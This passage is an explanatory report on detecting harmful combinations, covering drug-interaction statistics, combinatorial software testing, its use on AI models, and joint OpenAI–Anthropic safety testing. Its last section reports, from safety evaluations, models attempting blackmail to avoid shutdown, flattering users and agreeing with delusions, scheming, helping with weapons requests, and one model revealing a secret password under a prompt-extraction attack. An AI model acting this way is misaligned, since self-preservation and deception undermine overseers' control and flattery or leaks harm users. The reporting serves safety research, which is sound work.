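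Eight pairs are too few to show how reliable either model is, and some of the negative results were almost certain to be right. One of the harmless pairs was ketoconazole with fexofenadine, the drug that replaced terfenadine. The database held only 46 reactions for patients taking both, so the additive model predicts about 0.1 cases of torsades de pointes. There would probably have been no cases even if the combination had made torsades five times as common.

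According to Norén and colleagues, multiplying does badly when a reaction is very rare without either drug because each drug's risk is then many times the background risk, and multiplying two such large ratios predicts an enormous risk for the pair. In the WHO database, rhabdomyolysis appeared in 25% of reports on cerivastatin without gemfibrozil, 4% of reports on gemfibrozil without cerivastatin and 0.1% of reports that listed neither. Multiplying the background share by both drugs' ratios predicts rhabdomyolysis in more than 1,000% of reports that list both.

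Of the 1,431 reports on the pair, 1,084 (76%) listed rhabdomyolysis. Logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies odds, avoids impossible percentages but still predicts about 94%. Because this is higher than the actual share, the method suggests that each drug made the other less harmful. The additive model predicts 27%, or about 391 reports.

### The Omega measure

Norén and colleagues turn the additive comparison into a score called Omega (Ω):

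Ω = log₂((observed reports + 0.5) ÷ (expected reports + 0.5)).

A score of 0 means that the pair has as many reports of the reaction as expected, and each extra point means roughly twice as many. If analysts expect three reports and find 12, the score is log₂(12.5 ÷ 3.5), or about 1.8. Without the 0.5 added to each count, it would be log₂(12 ÷ 3), or 2.

The halves matter more when the numbers are small. Most drug pairs have few reports and most reactions are rare, so the expected number is often far below one. If analysts expect 0.01 reports and find one, the plain ratio is 100, based on a single patient. With the halves added, the ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.51, or about 3. For cerivastatin with gemfibrozil, the numbers are large, and Ω is 1.47 with or without the halves. Norén and colleagues chose 0.5 because, in the WHO database, it was just enough to prevent signals based on fewer than three reports.

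Analysts also need to allow for chance, so they use the lower end of a 95% interval around Ω and raise a signal only if it is above 0. A simple approximation is

lower limit = Ω − 1.96 ÷ (0.693 × √observed reports).

For 12 observed reports, the amount subtracted is 0.82, so the lower limit is about 1.0 and the pair counts as a signal. The more exact method that Norén and colleagues use gives about 0.9. For the single report with 0.01 expected, the limit is about −1.3, so that pair does not count as a signal.

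Norén and colleagues advise against showing experts Ω without the observed and expected shares, which make it easier to see why a combination stands out and to question whether it should.

### Paroxetine and pravastatin

All these measures work only if someone has reported the reaction. In *A novel signal detection algorithm for identifying hidden drug-drug interactions*, Tatonetti, Fernald and Altman (2011) used the other side effects that patients reported to look for interactions that doctors had missed. They started with FDA reports that listed only one drug and trained a statistical model to recognise drugs that affect blood sugar. The most useful clues included high blood sugar, tingling and nausea. They then applied the model to reports that listed exactly two drugs.

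The model picked out 31 pairs. In 23 of them, at least one drug was already known to affect blood sugar. The highest-ranked of the other eight was paroxetine, an antidepressant, with pravastatin, a cholesterol drug. Both were among the most widely used drugs in the world. No report on a patient taking both drugs had listed raised blood sugar.

Tatonetti and colleagues next searched the records of Stanford's hospital. They found eight patients whose blood sugar had been measured before and after they began taking both drugs, and the average had risen by 22.6 milligrams per decilitre. It did not rise in patients who took only one of the drugs or in patients who took similar pairs of drugs. The group found the same result in records from two other hospital systems, and also found higher blood sugar in mice that received both drugs.

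Internet searches also seemed to support the finding. Pharmacy Times' *Web search data can help reveal adverse drug interactions* describes a study of search logs from before the interaction became public. About 10% of people who searched for both drugs also searched for terms linked to high blood sugar, compared with 5% of those who searched for paroxetine, 4% of those who searched for pravastatin and 0.3% of all users. But if the separate rates add, we would expect 5 + 4 − 0.3 = 8.7% among people who searched for both, so the excess is only slightly more than one percentage point.

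Larger studies of patients did not confirm the danger. *Incidence Of Type 2 Diabetes Among Patients Exposed To The Combination* (2015) used two insurance databases with more than 700,000 new users of pravastatin or paroxetine. People who took both drugs had 1.05 times the risk of developing type 2 diabetes in one database and 0.94 times in the other, compared with people who took only pravastatin. Compared with people who took only paroxetine, they had 1.03 and 1.02 times the risk. Most patients were followed only briefly, so a small rise in blood sugar might not have led to a diagnosis. However, other researchers compared blood sugar directly and also found no significant difference between patients on this pair and patients on similar pairs.

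The original evidence that the two drugs together raise blood sugar came from several sources, but the hospital comparison began with very few patients, who were not randomly assigned to the drugs. If the effect exists, it is probably small, but *Statins and Antidepressants* (2022) still tells doctors that the pair may have it.

Tatonetti and colleagues caught another false alarm themselves. Their search suggested that warfarin, a blood thinner, and the antibiotic moxifloxacin damage the kidneys together. At Stanford, 12% of patients on both drugs were later diagnosed with kidney trouble, compared with 5% on moxifloxacin and 4% on warfarin. But doctors prefer moxifloxacin for patients whose kidneys already work badly, because the body does not clear it through the kidneys. When the researchers accounted for kidney function before treatment, the effect was no longer significant. They could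 not have found this from the FDA reports alone, because they needed laboratory results from before the patients started the drugs.

### The missing count of users

The most basic weakness of the reports is that they don't show how many people took the drugs. A thousand reports on a pair could mean that it harms nearly everyone who takes it or almost no one. Using shares of reports only partly avoids this problem. If two drugs together doubled the rate of every reaction, each reaction's share would stay the same, and neither the PRR nor Ω would show anything unusual.

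For single drugs, regulators can use prescription counts to turn death reports into rates. FDA scientists counted 31 deaths from rhabdomyolysis among cerivastatin users by June 2001, and 42 among users of five other statins. Doctors had written 9.8 million prescriptions for cerivastatin and 474 million for the others. Cerivastatin's rate was therefore 3.16 deaths per million prescriptions, about 36 times the rate of 0.09 for the other statins.

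To calculate how often a pair of drugs causes harm, analysts need to know how many people took both, which sales figures don't show. Bayer's scientists calculated that the rate of rhabdomyolysis was 855 times as high for cerivastatin with gemfibrozil as for atorvastatin with gemfibrozil. But they appear to have divided the cases by all prescriptions for each statin, including those for patients who never took gemfibrozil, so the comparison is fair only if similar shares of patients on each statin took gemfibrozil. It also rests on a single atorvastatin case, so the true ratio could be very different, though still large. Insurance and medical records, such as those that the FDA's Sentinel network searches, can show who took both drugs and stayed well.

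### Uneven reporting and repeated reports

Doctors report only some of the reactions they see, and they report some kinds more often than others. However, Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues show in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* that some kinds of under-reporting don't affect the reporting odds ratio, which is similar to the PRR but compares odds instead of shares. Suppose doctors report 10% of all reactions to a new drug but only 2% of reactions to older ones. The higher rate increases the new drug's reports of every kind by the same factor, so the odds that one of them describes rhabdomyolysis stay the same. Norén and colleagues make a similar point about their expected count for pairs.

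The defence fails when people become more likely to report a particular reaction to a particular drug or pair of drugs, for example after a news story or a lawsuit. When Norén and colleagues searched the whole WHO database, cerivastatin with gemfibrozil scored very highly for depression and neurological disorders as well as for muscle damage. About 600 very similar reports came from one law firm, so they were not independent observations, even though they described different patients.

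Several people may also report the same case. *Comparative safety profiles of spironolactone, eplerenone, and finerenone* follows the FDA's usual remedy of keeping only the latest report for each case number. This misses duplicates when the same patient appears under two case numbers. Norén and colleagues used software that flags suspiciously similar reports, but 25 reports of crossed eyes fell just below its threshold. Those reports all listed the same five drugs and produced 10 of the 20 strongest results in the search.

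A small cluster of duplicate reports can dominate the data on a rare combination, as happened with the crossed-eye reports. Thakrar and colleagues argue that duplicates are unlikely to bias the result, because they raise the total number of reports as well as the number for the reaction, but that would be true only if duplicates were spread evenly.

Even a misleading statistic can be useful if someone reads the reports behind it. Fifty-one reports of "drug abuse" listed both celecoxib, a painkiller, and citalopram, an antidepressant. Pharmacists had confused their brand names, Celebrex and Celexa, and handed out the wrong drug, so the patients had not taken both.

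### Thousands of signals and no agreed method

The WHO search produced 14,927 signals, each consisting of two drugs and a reaction. Experts can't investigate that many, and chance alone will produce many signals. In *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods*, Jung and Jung (2024) created artificial reports in which they knew whether an interaction existed. When the risks of two drugs simply added, Ω gave a false alarm in 0.1% to 5.5% of trials, depending on the scenario. At those rates, a search of 100,000 harmless combinations would produce 100 to 5,500 false alarms.

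A stricter threshold would miss more real interactions. Ω already misses many when there are few reports, so many patients may suffer a reaction before it detects the interaction. In one scenario, the drugs had no effect on the reaction separately but made it five times as common together. Ω detected the interaction in 9% of trials when there were one or two reports on average, in 58% when there were six, and in all trials when there were 51.

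Hult and colleagues (2020) at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which maintains the WHO database, used further filters to choose which signals experts should examine. Their work produced three warnings about drug interactions. They note that few organisations routinely search for harmful drug pairs in this way.

Analysts also disagree about which method to use. *Detecting drug-drug interactions between therapies for COVID-19 and concomitant medications* says no method is standard, and uses logistic regression to adjust for differences such as age and sex before calculating additive and multiplicative interactions. Jung and Jung compared six methods and recommend using several together. In one of their scenarios, with about 81 reports on the drug pair, five methods found the interaction every time, but the multiplicative model found it in fewer than 3% of trials.

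The multiplicative model was bound to find no interaction in this scenario. The reaction appeared in 0.1% of reports with neither drug, 0.2% with one, 0.4% with the other and 0.8% with both. Since 0.2 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 0.8, the pair was exactly as risky as multiplying predicts. Some of the disagreement between methods therefore comes from different definitions of an interaction, and collecting more reports would not resolve it.

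Requiring all the methods to agree can miss dangerous pairs. *Assessing the risk of adverse drug events from combining aromatase inhibitors* counts a pair as a signal only if Ω, the additive model, the multiplicative model and a chi-squared test all exceed their thresholds. This rule is reasonable for choosing a few strong candidates for further study. But it would reject cisapride with erythromycin in the FDA's data and cerivastatin with gemfibrozil in the WHO's, even though both combinations are dangerous.

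Jung and Jung's simulations can't show which method works best in practice, because their artificial reports leave out duplicates, the effect of lawsuits on reporting, and doctors' reasons for choosing a drug. *A reference set of clinically relevant adverse drug-drug interactions* provides a public list of known interactions for testing methods on real reports. Such tests are more realistic, but doctors who know about an interaction may report it more readily or stop prescribing the pair, so a method that detects known interactions may not work as well on new ones.

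## How software testers cover many combinations with few tests

A single test of a program fixes all its settings at once, so it checks many combinations together. This helps software testers find bad combinations before anyone uses the program. Drug companies can predict many interactions because they know which enzymes the drugs share, and regulators find others from reports of harmed patients, but software testers usually have nothing like a shared enzyme to measure.

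Software testers look for faults that resemble interaction harms. NASA (2012) describes a failure that occurred only when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. A tester who tried each of those settings with the other at an ordinary value would have missed the failure.

### Three settings in four tests

Suppose a program has three on/off settings, A, B and C, which makes eight possible combinations. A tester who suspects that some pair of settings causes trouble needs to check each pair in all four states: both off, both on, and each on without the other. Three pairs with four states each make 12 states to check, and four tests can cover them all.

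| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four states. Three tests would not be enough, because A and B alone have four states and each test covers only one.

A *factor* is anything the tester varies, and its possible settings are its *values*. The table is a *covering array*, a small set of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. Such a set has *t-way coverage*, or *pairwise* coverage when t is 2. The four tests have pairwise coverage but not 3-way coverage, because none of them turns on A, B and C together. They would miss a failure that needs all three.

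A failed test does not show which combination caused the failure. If only test 2 fails, the cause could be A off with B on, A off with C on, or B and C both on. The tester can then run the program with everything on, which includes only the last of those pairs.

The savings grow quickly with the number of settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a tutorial from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a word processor with ten formatting options, such as bold and underline, each of which can be on or off. These make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests cover every possible setting of any three options. There are 120 ways to choose three options and eight ways to set each choice, which makes 960 triples. Each test covers 120 triples, so eight tests would be enough if no triple appeared twice, but some repetition is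 unavoidable.

Covering every pair of settings takes even fewer tests. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact minimum number of tests for on/off settings. The largest number of settings that N tests can cover is the number of ways to choose N/2 items (rounded up) from N − 1. Four tests can cover three settings, six can cover ten, and 14 can cover 1,716, so a program with a thousand on/off settings needs only 14 tests to cover every pair.

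### What makes an array grow

For n factors with v values each, the number of tests in a t-way covering array is roughly proportional to

vᵗ × log n.

Kuhn and colleagues list the sizes of arrays that ACTS, NIST's free program for generating them, produces.

| Factors | Values per factor | Tests for every pair | Tests for every triple | Tests for every 4-way combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 42 |
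| 10 | 4 | 30 | 151 | 657 |
| 20 | 4 | 37 | 209 | 1,126 |
| 10 | 8 | 117 | 1,214 | 12,010 |

The number of tests grows slowly as factors are added but quickly as each factor takes more values. Going from 10 to 20 factors with four values each raises the number of possible combinations from about a million to about a trillion, but adds only 58 tests for triples. Doubling the values per factor from four to eight multiplies the tests for triples by eight (2³). Moving from triples to 4-way combinations also multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of values per factor. NIST advises testers to keep each factor below about ten values, but it has generated test sets for more than 2,000 factors.

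Covering every combination of values for any t factors also requires a minimum number of tests. Each test covers only one combination of values for the t factors with the most possible values, so the minimum is the number of those combinations. For example, a program may have to run on three operating systems and three databases, with two choices each of browser, processor and network protocol, for a total of 72 configurations. Pairwise coverage needs at least 3 × 3 = 9 tests, and Kuhn and colleagues do it in ten. The minimum can be high for AI agents, because two factors that can each be any of 60 models need at least 3,600 tests.

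### Building an array one factor at a time

ACTS does not always find the smallest array. It uses 20 tests to cover the triples of ten on/off settings, although 13 are enough. Finding the smallest array can take far too long, so most tools produce one that is small but not necessarily the smallest. ACTS uses IPOG (in-parameter-order-general), a method by Yu Lei and colleagues that works as follows.

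1. Put the factors in order, with those that have the most values first. Write one test for every combination of the first t factors.
2. Add the next factor as a new column. Go through the existing tests in turn and give each one the value of the new factor that covers the most combinations still missing.
3. If some combinations are still missing, fit them into blanks in existing tests where possible. Otherwise write new tests for them, leaving blank any factor that doesn't matter.
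4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every factor has a column, then fill the remaining blanks with any values.

For pairs of on/off settings, IPOG starts with the four combinations of A and B, then adds C. In test 1, where A and B are off, either value of C covers two new pairs, so suppose IPOG sets C to off. In test 2, where only B is on, IPOG turns C on because that covers two new pairs. Turning C off would cover only one, since test 1 already has A and C both off. By the same reasoning, C is on in test 3 and off in test 4, which gives the four tests in the table above.

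Adding a fourth setting, D, requires two more tests. Step 2 sets D to off, on, off and on in the four existing tests, which leaves no test with B on and D off, or with B off and D on. Step 3 adds a test for each missing pair, making six tests, still far fewer than the 16 possible combinations. The smallest possible array has five tests: one with everything on and four with a different single setting on in each. IPOG doesn't find this array because it never changes a value it has already set.

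### Excluding impossible combinations

Some combinations can't occur. For example, text can't be both subscript and superscript. The tester can't simply delete the tests that include an impossible combination, because those tests also cover other pairs.

Forbidding a combination can increase the number of tests needed. Suppose that in the first example A and C can't both be on. Test 3 is then impossible, but it was the only test with A on and B off, and the only one with C on and B off. The tester has to replace it with two tests, one with only A on and one with only C on. That makes five tests, and no set of four would be enough.

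A tool based on IPOG can exclude impossible combinations while it builds the array. It first removes them from the list of combinations it has to cover. Before it fills in a value, it checks whether the test could still be completed without breaking a rule, and if not, it tries another value.

The tool also has to work out what the rules imply. Serra and colleagues give an example in which A can be on only if B is, and B can be on only if C is. A therefore can't be on while C is off, even though no rule mentions the two together. A tool that missed this would search for a test with A on and C off, which can't exist.

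Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest pairwise array for on/off settings is easy without forbidden pairs but NP-hard with them, so no known method is fast for every large case. They developed an exact method and a faster approximate one that often finds the smallest array too. Both methods rely on the observation that good arrays tend to turn each setting on in about half the tests.

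When testers want to cover every pair of values, a rule that forbids a combination of three or more may not add any tests. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases. One rule forbids a specific combination of operating system, browser and network, which removes two of the 36 configurations. Every pair is still possible, and nine tests cover them all. Nine is the minimum because each of the nine pairs of operating system and browser needs its own test.

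### How many factors a failure needs

A t-way array includes every combination of t values that could cause a failure. How large t must be depends on how many factors it takes to cause real failures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a large scientific database that NASA was developing, and compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. NIST later added data on network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance program. The table gives the percentage of failures that need no more than the stated number of factors.

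| Type of software | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

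Pairwise tests would be certain to trigger 97% of the medical device failures but only 62% of those in network security. They would also trigger some of the rest by chance, since a pairwise array contains many larger combinations. 4-way tests would be certain to trigger at least 89% of the failures in every type of software in the table.

These figures have weaknesses. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls gave enough detail to count the factors. Some browser and server reports did not make clear which conditions were necessary, so the researchers may have counted too many conditions. According to NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, researchers planted the collision-avoidance errors instead of studying ones that arose naturally.

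One possible reason for the pattern is that programs rarely make decisions that depend on many variables. Of 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. Failures tended to need more factors than this in four of the six types of software in the table, where only 53% to 76% needed one or two. Kuhn and colleagues suggest in the tutorial that testing and use remove the simple faults first, leaving the complicated ones. This explanation fits the network security products, which were already in use, but not the medical devices, which were also in use and had some of the simplest failures.

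A tester rarely knows the right t in advance. The tutorial recommends starting with pairs and increasing t until the tests find no new failures, then perhaps going one level higher to be safe.

The data also can't include failures that nobody has triggered. A researcher interviewed in *Conversations*, from the programmers' magazine DDJ, concedes that the NIST evidence is retrospective. If a failure needs particular values of seven factors, and each factor has four equally likely values, it occurs in an average of one in 16,384 uses. It might never reach a database of error reports, or nobody might work out what caused it.

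NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that, in several studies, 4-way to 6-way tests found every fault that exhaustive testing found. This is better evidence than error reports because exhaustive testing tries every combination. But exhaustive testing is possible only for programs with few combinations, so the result may not apply to larger ones. NIST calls combinatorial testing "effectively exhaustive", with the qualification "within reason".

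### When random tests do nearly as well

Choosing every value at random is much simpler than building an array. With ten factors of ten values each, a random test has a 1 in 100 chance of including any given pair of values, so 172 random tests have about an 18% chance (0.99¹⁷²) of all missing it. They should therefore cover about 82% of pairs, which is what Kuhn and colleagues measured. An ACTS array of 172 tests covers every pair.

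The gap narrows in larger problems. With 20 such factors, a random set as large as the 4-way array covers 99.2% of 4-way combinations. But random testing needs many more tests to cover the last few combinations. For ten factors with four values each, an array covers every triple in 151 tests, while random testing needed 914. A small gap also matters more when a program has many faults. If random tests have a 99% chance of finding each of 20 independent faults, they have only an 82% chance of finding all of them.

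Studies disagree on whether combinatorial or random testing finds more faults. In one comparison that Kuhn and colleagues discuss, pairwise tests detected slightly fewer problems than the same number of random tests. They suggest that the random tests may have included more 4-way and 5-way combinations. A very compact array can also find fewer faults than one with more tests than necessary, because its tests include fewer of these larger combinations.

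A tester can also combine the methods by running random or existing tests, measuring which combinations they cover, and adding tests for the rest. NIST lists a set of tests for spacecraft control software that covered 94% of pairs, 83% of triples and 54% of 5-way combinations. Qin and colleagues compared several measures on 295,624 sets of tests for open-source programs, and found that the share of value combinations covered predicted how well a set detects faults. Measures of how evenly the tests are distributed generally took less computing to calculate.

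This result supports using coverage to judge test quality, even when coverage is incomplete. A company could therefore report the percentage of combinations it has tested, as well as whether its tests passed.

### Knowing the right answer and the right order

A covering array specifies which combinations to test but not the correct results, so testers need another way to tell which tests failed. The easiest is to look only for crashes. Programmers can also write checks into the code, such as a rule that a balance must never be negative. In tests of smart cards, such checks found 80% to 90% of errors. Testers can also build a separate mathematical model of the program and use it to calculate the correct result for each test, but this takes more work.

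Some failures also depend on the order of events. A program may fail if a user connects device A after device B but work if the user connects them in the opposite order. In their 2004 study, Kuhn and colleagues warned that ordinary covering arrays may work less well for such software. NIST later developed *sequence covering arrays*, sets of tests in which any t events occur in every possible order, though other events may come between them.

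Two tests are always enough to cover both orders of every pair of events. One test runs all the events in any order, and the other runs them in reverse. Six events have 720 possible orders, but ten tests include every order of any three events. NIST used this approach on a laptop system in which operators had to start the computer, open an application, run a scan and connect five devices. About 7,000 orders were valid and meaningfully different, and the testers used 19 tests.

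Sequence arrays cover the order of events but not the time between them. They also require the tester to control that order, which is harder with AI agents that choose their own next steps.

### Trying the method on AI models

Researchers first applied combinatorial testing to neural networks by treating a network's internal units as the factors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes *DeepCT*, which generates inputs until it has covered enough combinations of those units' activity. This can take a lot of computing for large models. Later work mostly varies the input instead. As *TestifAI* (2026) notes, combinatorial testing assumes that most failures each involve only a few factors, and the NIST data on this come from conventional software.

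*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) directly compares covering arrays with other methods for testing models that answer questions about pictures. Wan and Wang changed the picture in one of five ways, such as blurring it, and the question in one of five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, which makes 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 400 combinations. They ran all 400 on 1,500 questions with each of four open models, so they knew exactly what a smaller set of tests would miss.

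Two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, failed under at least one combination of changes on 29% and 26% of the questions that they had answered correctly with no change and with each change alone. For example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when either the picture was blurred or the question had mistaken characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were made. The models failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions, so an average score would have hidden the problem. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90% failed again.

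They then compared ways of choosing 25 tests per question. The table shows the percentage of the vulnerable questions that each method found.

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 43 | 44 |
| pairwise covering array | 53 | 57 |
| strongest changes first | 65 | 68 |
| combinations that most often made other models fail | 80 | 80 |

The arrays beat random choice, but starting with the strongest changes beat even the best of 64 arrays. Wan and Wang explain that the failures depended on particular combinations of all four factors: the type and strength of the picture change and of the question change. A pairwise array isn't guaranteed to include those combinations, and covering every four-way combination would take all 400 tests.

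The guarantee also depends on how the tester defines the factors. If the tester treats the picture as one factor and the question as the other, each with 20 altered versions as its values, pairwise coverage would need all 400 tests. Two testers could therefore both report full pairwise coverage, one after 25 tests and the other after 400.

Other models' past failures were the best guide, but collecting them from scratch would have taken at least 327,000 model responses. Using them is practical mainly when testers can already see the results of earlier tests.

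In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) reported that covering arrays based on 4-way combinations found about as many chatbot failures as random tests. They gave six models harmful requests that varied in features such as topic, politeness, slang and spelling, and also tested assistants that recommend places to drivers, including one from BMW. Evolutionary search, which keeps the tests that produce the worst answers and mixes their features to make new ones, found 2.5 times as many failures on average as the other methods.

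The method that found more failures did not always find more kinds of failure. When the researchers grouped similar failures in the harmful-request test, the 4-way tests on DeepSeek-V3 found 88% of the groups and the evolutionary search found 79%. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were harder to find, the search found 98% and the 4-way tests found 96%. Evolutionary search is a good way to show that a model can fail, but a covering array may be more useful for learning the range of ways it fails.

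Sorokin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge which answers were failures. It scored 0.79 for harmful requests and 0.71 for the driving assistants, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed failures and false alarms lower the score. So some of the failures found in such a test are not real, and some real failures are counted as passes.

Covering arrays have another limitation with language models, because they count a combination as covered after a single test. One test is enough for a program that always gives the same result with the same settings, but a language model may not. If a combination makes an agent fail in 5% of runs, one test will miss the failure 95% of the time. A tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The 13 tests for ten on/off settings then become 767 runs, though testing all 1,024 combinations as thoroughly would take more than 60,000.

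## Attempts at joint testing by AI companies and governments

Covering arrays reduce the number of combinations to test, but a tester still needs access to all the models involved. Public models are easy to access. Lee's pricing experiment, for example, put models from four developers in one market. A developer can also test its own unreleased model against its rivals' public ones, if their terms of use allow it. Only a test between two unreleased models requires the companies to cooperate, either directly or through a third party that both trust. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have discussed several forms of cooperation since 2025 but have completed only one, which tested each model separately.

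### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and published the results alongside those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, Anthropic left out o3-pro because it did not work with the interface Anthropic's testing software supports best.

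OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which paying customers' software uses to send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, such as filters that block dangerous requests before the model answers. With the filters on, a tester might learn only that the filters work. The models kept their trained tendency to refuse some requests, but because some outside safeguards were relaxed, the results describe the models better than they describe the products customers use.

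Neither company gave a Claude agent and an OpenAI agent a task to do together, so they tested none of the eight possible pairings of the two Claude models with the four OpenAI models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes the assessments as "simultaneous", meaning only that the two companies worked at the same time.

Anthropic's method put models from both developers in the same conversation. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents built on Claude questioned the models under test and invented situations that might provoke bad behaviour. One of these agents carried out 50 investigations of each model, with about 100 turns in each. But Claude was the examiner in these conversations, and Anthropic scored only the behaviour of the model being tested. An agent told to look for faults behaves differently from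 one told to buy restaurant supplies, so the conversations provide little evidence of how Claude would treat an OpenAI agent in a sale.

The table gives OpenAI's main results for the Claude models.

| What OpenAI tested | Result for the Claude models |
|---|---|
| Obeying the deployer's instructions when a user's requests conflict with them | slightly better than o3, and further ahead of the other OpenAI models |
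| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) | worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without inventing facts | refused up to 70% of questions, with low accuracy on the rest |
| Scheming, such as deceiving the user in pursuit of a goal | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off |

In Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons or planning a terrorist attack. Every model sometimes flattered its user, in some cases by agreeing with delusions. When Anthropic built a scenario with a clear opportunity and a strong incentive for blackmail, every model attempted it to avoid being shut down.

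Some of these results are relevant to how agents will treat one another. In one OpenAI test, the tester hides a password in the model's instructions and sends messages designed to extract it. An agent negotiating for a buyer has a similar secret, the highest price the buyer will pay. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 kept the password secret every time. On a harder version of the test, Opus 4 once recognised the attack and explained that it would not fall for it, but then revealed the password.

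A live counterparty can change its approach after each refusal, but OpenAI prepared its messages in advance. In its test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI took conversations that people had developed by looking for weaknesses in particular models and replayed them to other models. It expected Claude to do well because the conversations targeted OpenAI's own models. Scripted counterparties would have the same problem if their designers had one developer's models in mind.

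The companies also had trouble scoring the results fairly. Anthropic relied on Claude models to summarise and score much of the material. Most of its tests ran the models through text-based software that did not follow OpenAI's recommended practice, which may have disadvantaged OpenAI's reasoning models. After OpenAI accounted for mistakes by its automatic grader, it found that Claude matched o3 in one jailbreaking scenario. The choice of judge would matter even more in a joint test, where a Claude model might have to decide whether the Claude agent or the GPT agent was at fault.

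OpenAI published its results on 27 August 2025, a few weeks after launching GPT-5, which was newer than the models tested. The exercise came too late to affect the release of any model it covered. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run and thought standard testing software would make them easier to repeat. It suggested independent evaluators such as the US and UK government institutes could help with this.

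Access to a rival's models can also end suddenly. Techzine (2025) reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests because of a dispute over its terms of use. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

### The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic did not complete

A contract could have made this access more dependable. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed one. A short Chinese account of the article, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. Under the agreement, which would have been legally binding, each company would have tested the other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each would have had API access to the models that the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to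 keep the other's data.

OpenAI and Anthropic held talks about testing each other's AI earlier in 2026, and both companies' lawyers were involved. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". The article is for investors and relies on another outlet's summary of the reporting, so it is weak evidence about how the talks ended. Secrecy, legal liability and competition law all give companies reasons to hesitate, but nobody has shown which of them mattered here.

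Tests of unreleased models most need an agreement between companies, but this one excluded them. Even if it had been completed, neither company could have found a dangerous combination before the other's model was released. The reported terms also do not mention running the two companies' agents together. API access would have allowed this, but the companies had the same kind of access in 2025 and used it to test models one at a time.

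The promise not to keep data could complicate a joint test, depending on what counts as data. In the hypothetical sale described earlier, a new seller and a new buyer produced 20 harmful runs per 1,000, 8 more than their separate rates predicted. A company could calculate that excess from four totals without keeping any messages. But someone who doubted the result would need the messages to check whether those 20 runs were harmful.

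Suppose an automatic judge wrongly marks 1% of runs as harmful. If it does this equally in all four pairings, each total rises by about 10, but the excess stays at 8 because the additive calculation adds two of the totals and subtracts the other two. If the judge makes these mistakes only when the two new agents meet, perhaps because it misreads their unusual way of writing, it adds 10 false cases to that pairing alone, which is enough to create the whole excess. The totals look the same whether or not the extra cases are real, so a company that had deleted the messages would have to run the test again to find out.

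Mutual testing still has prominent supporters. Ehsan reports that Elon Musk proposed something similar at a conference, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called it "the smartest safety idea in months".

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed a more permanent arrangement with Google, in the form of a standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI soon confirmed the work. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, says in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) that its discussions with the other two companies began several weeks earlier. Digital Journal's *OpenAI,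 Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

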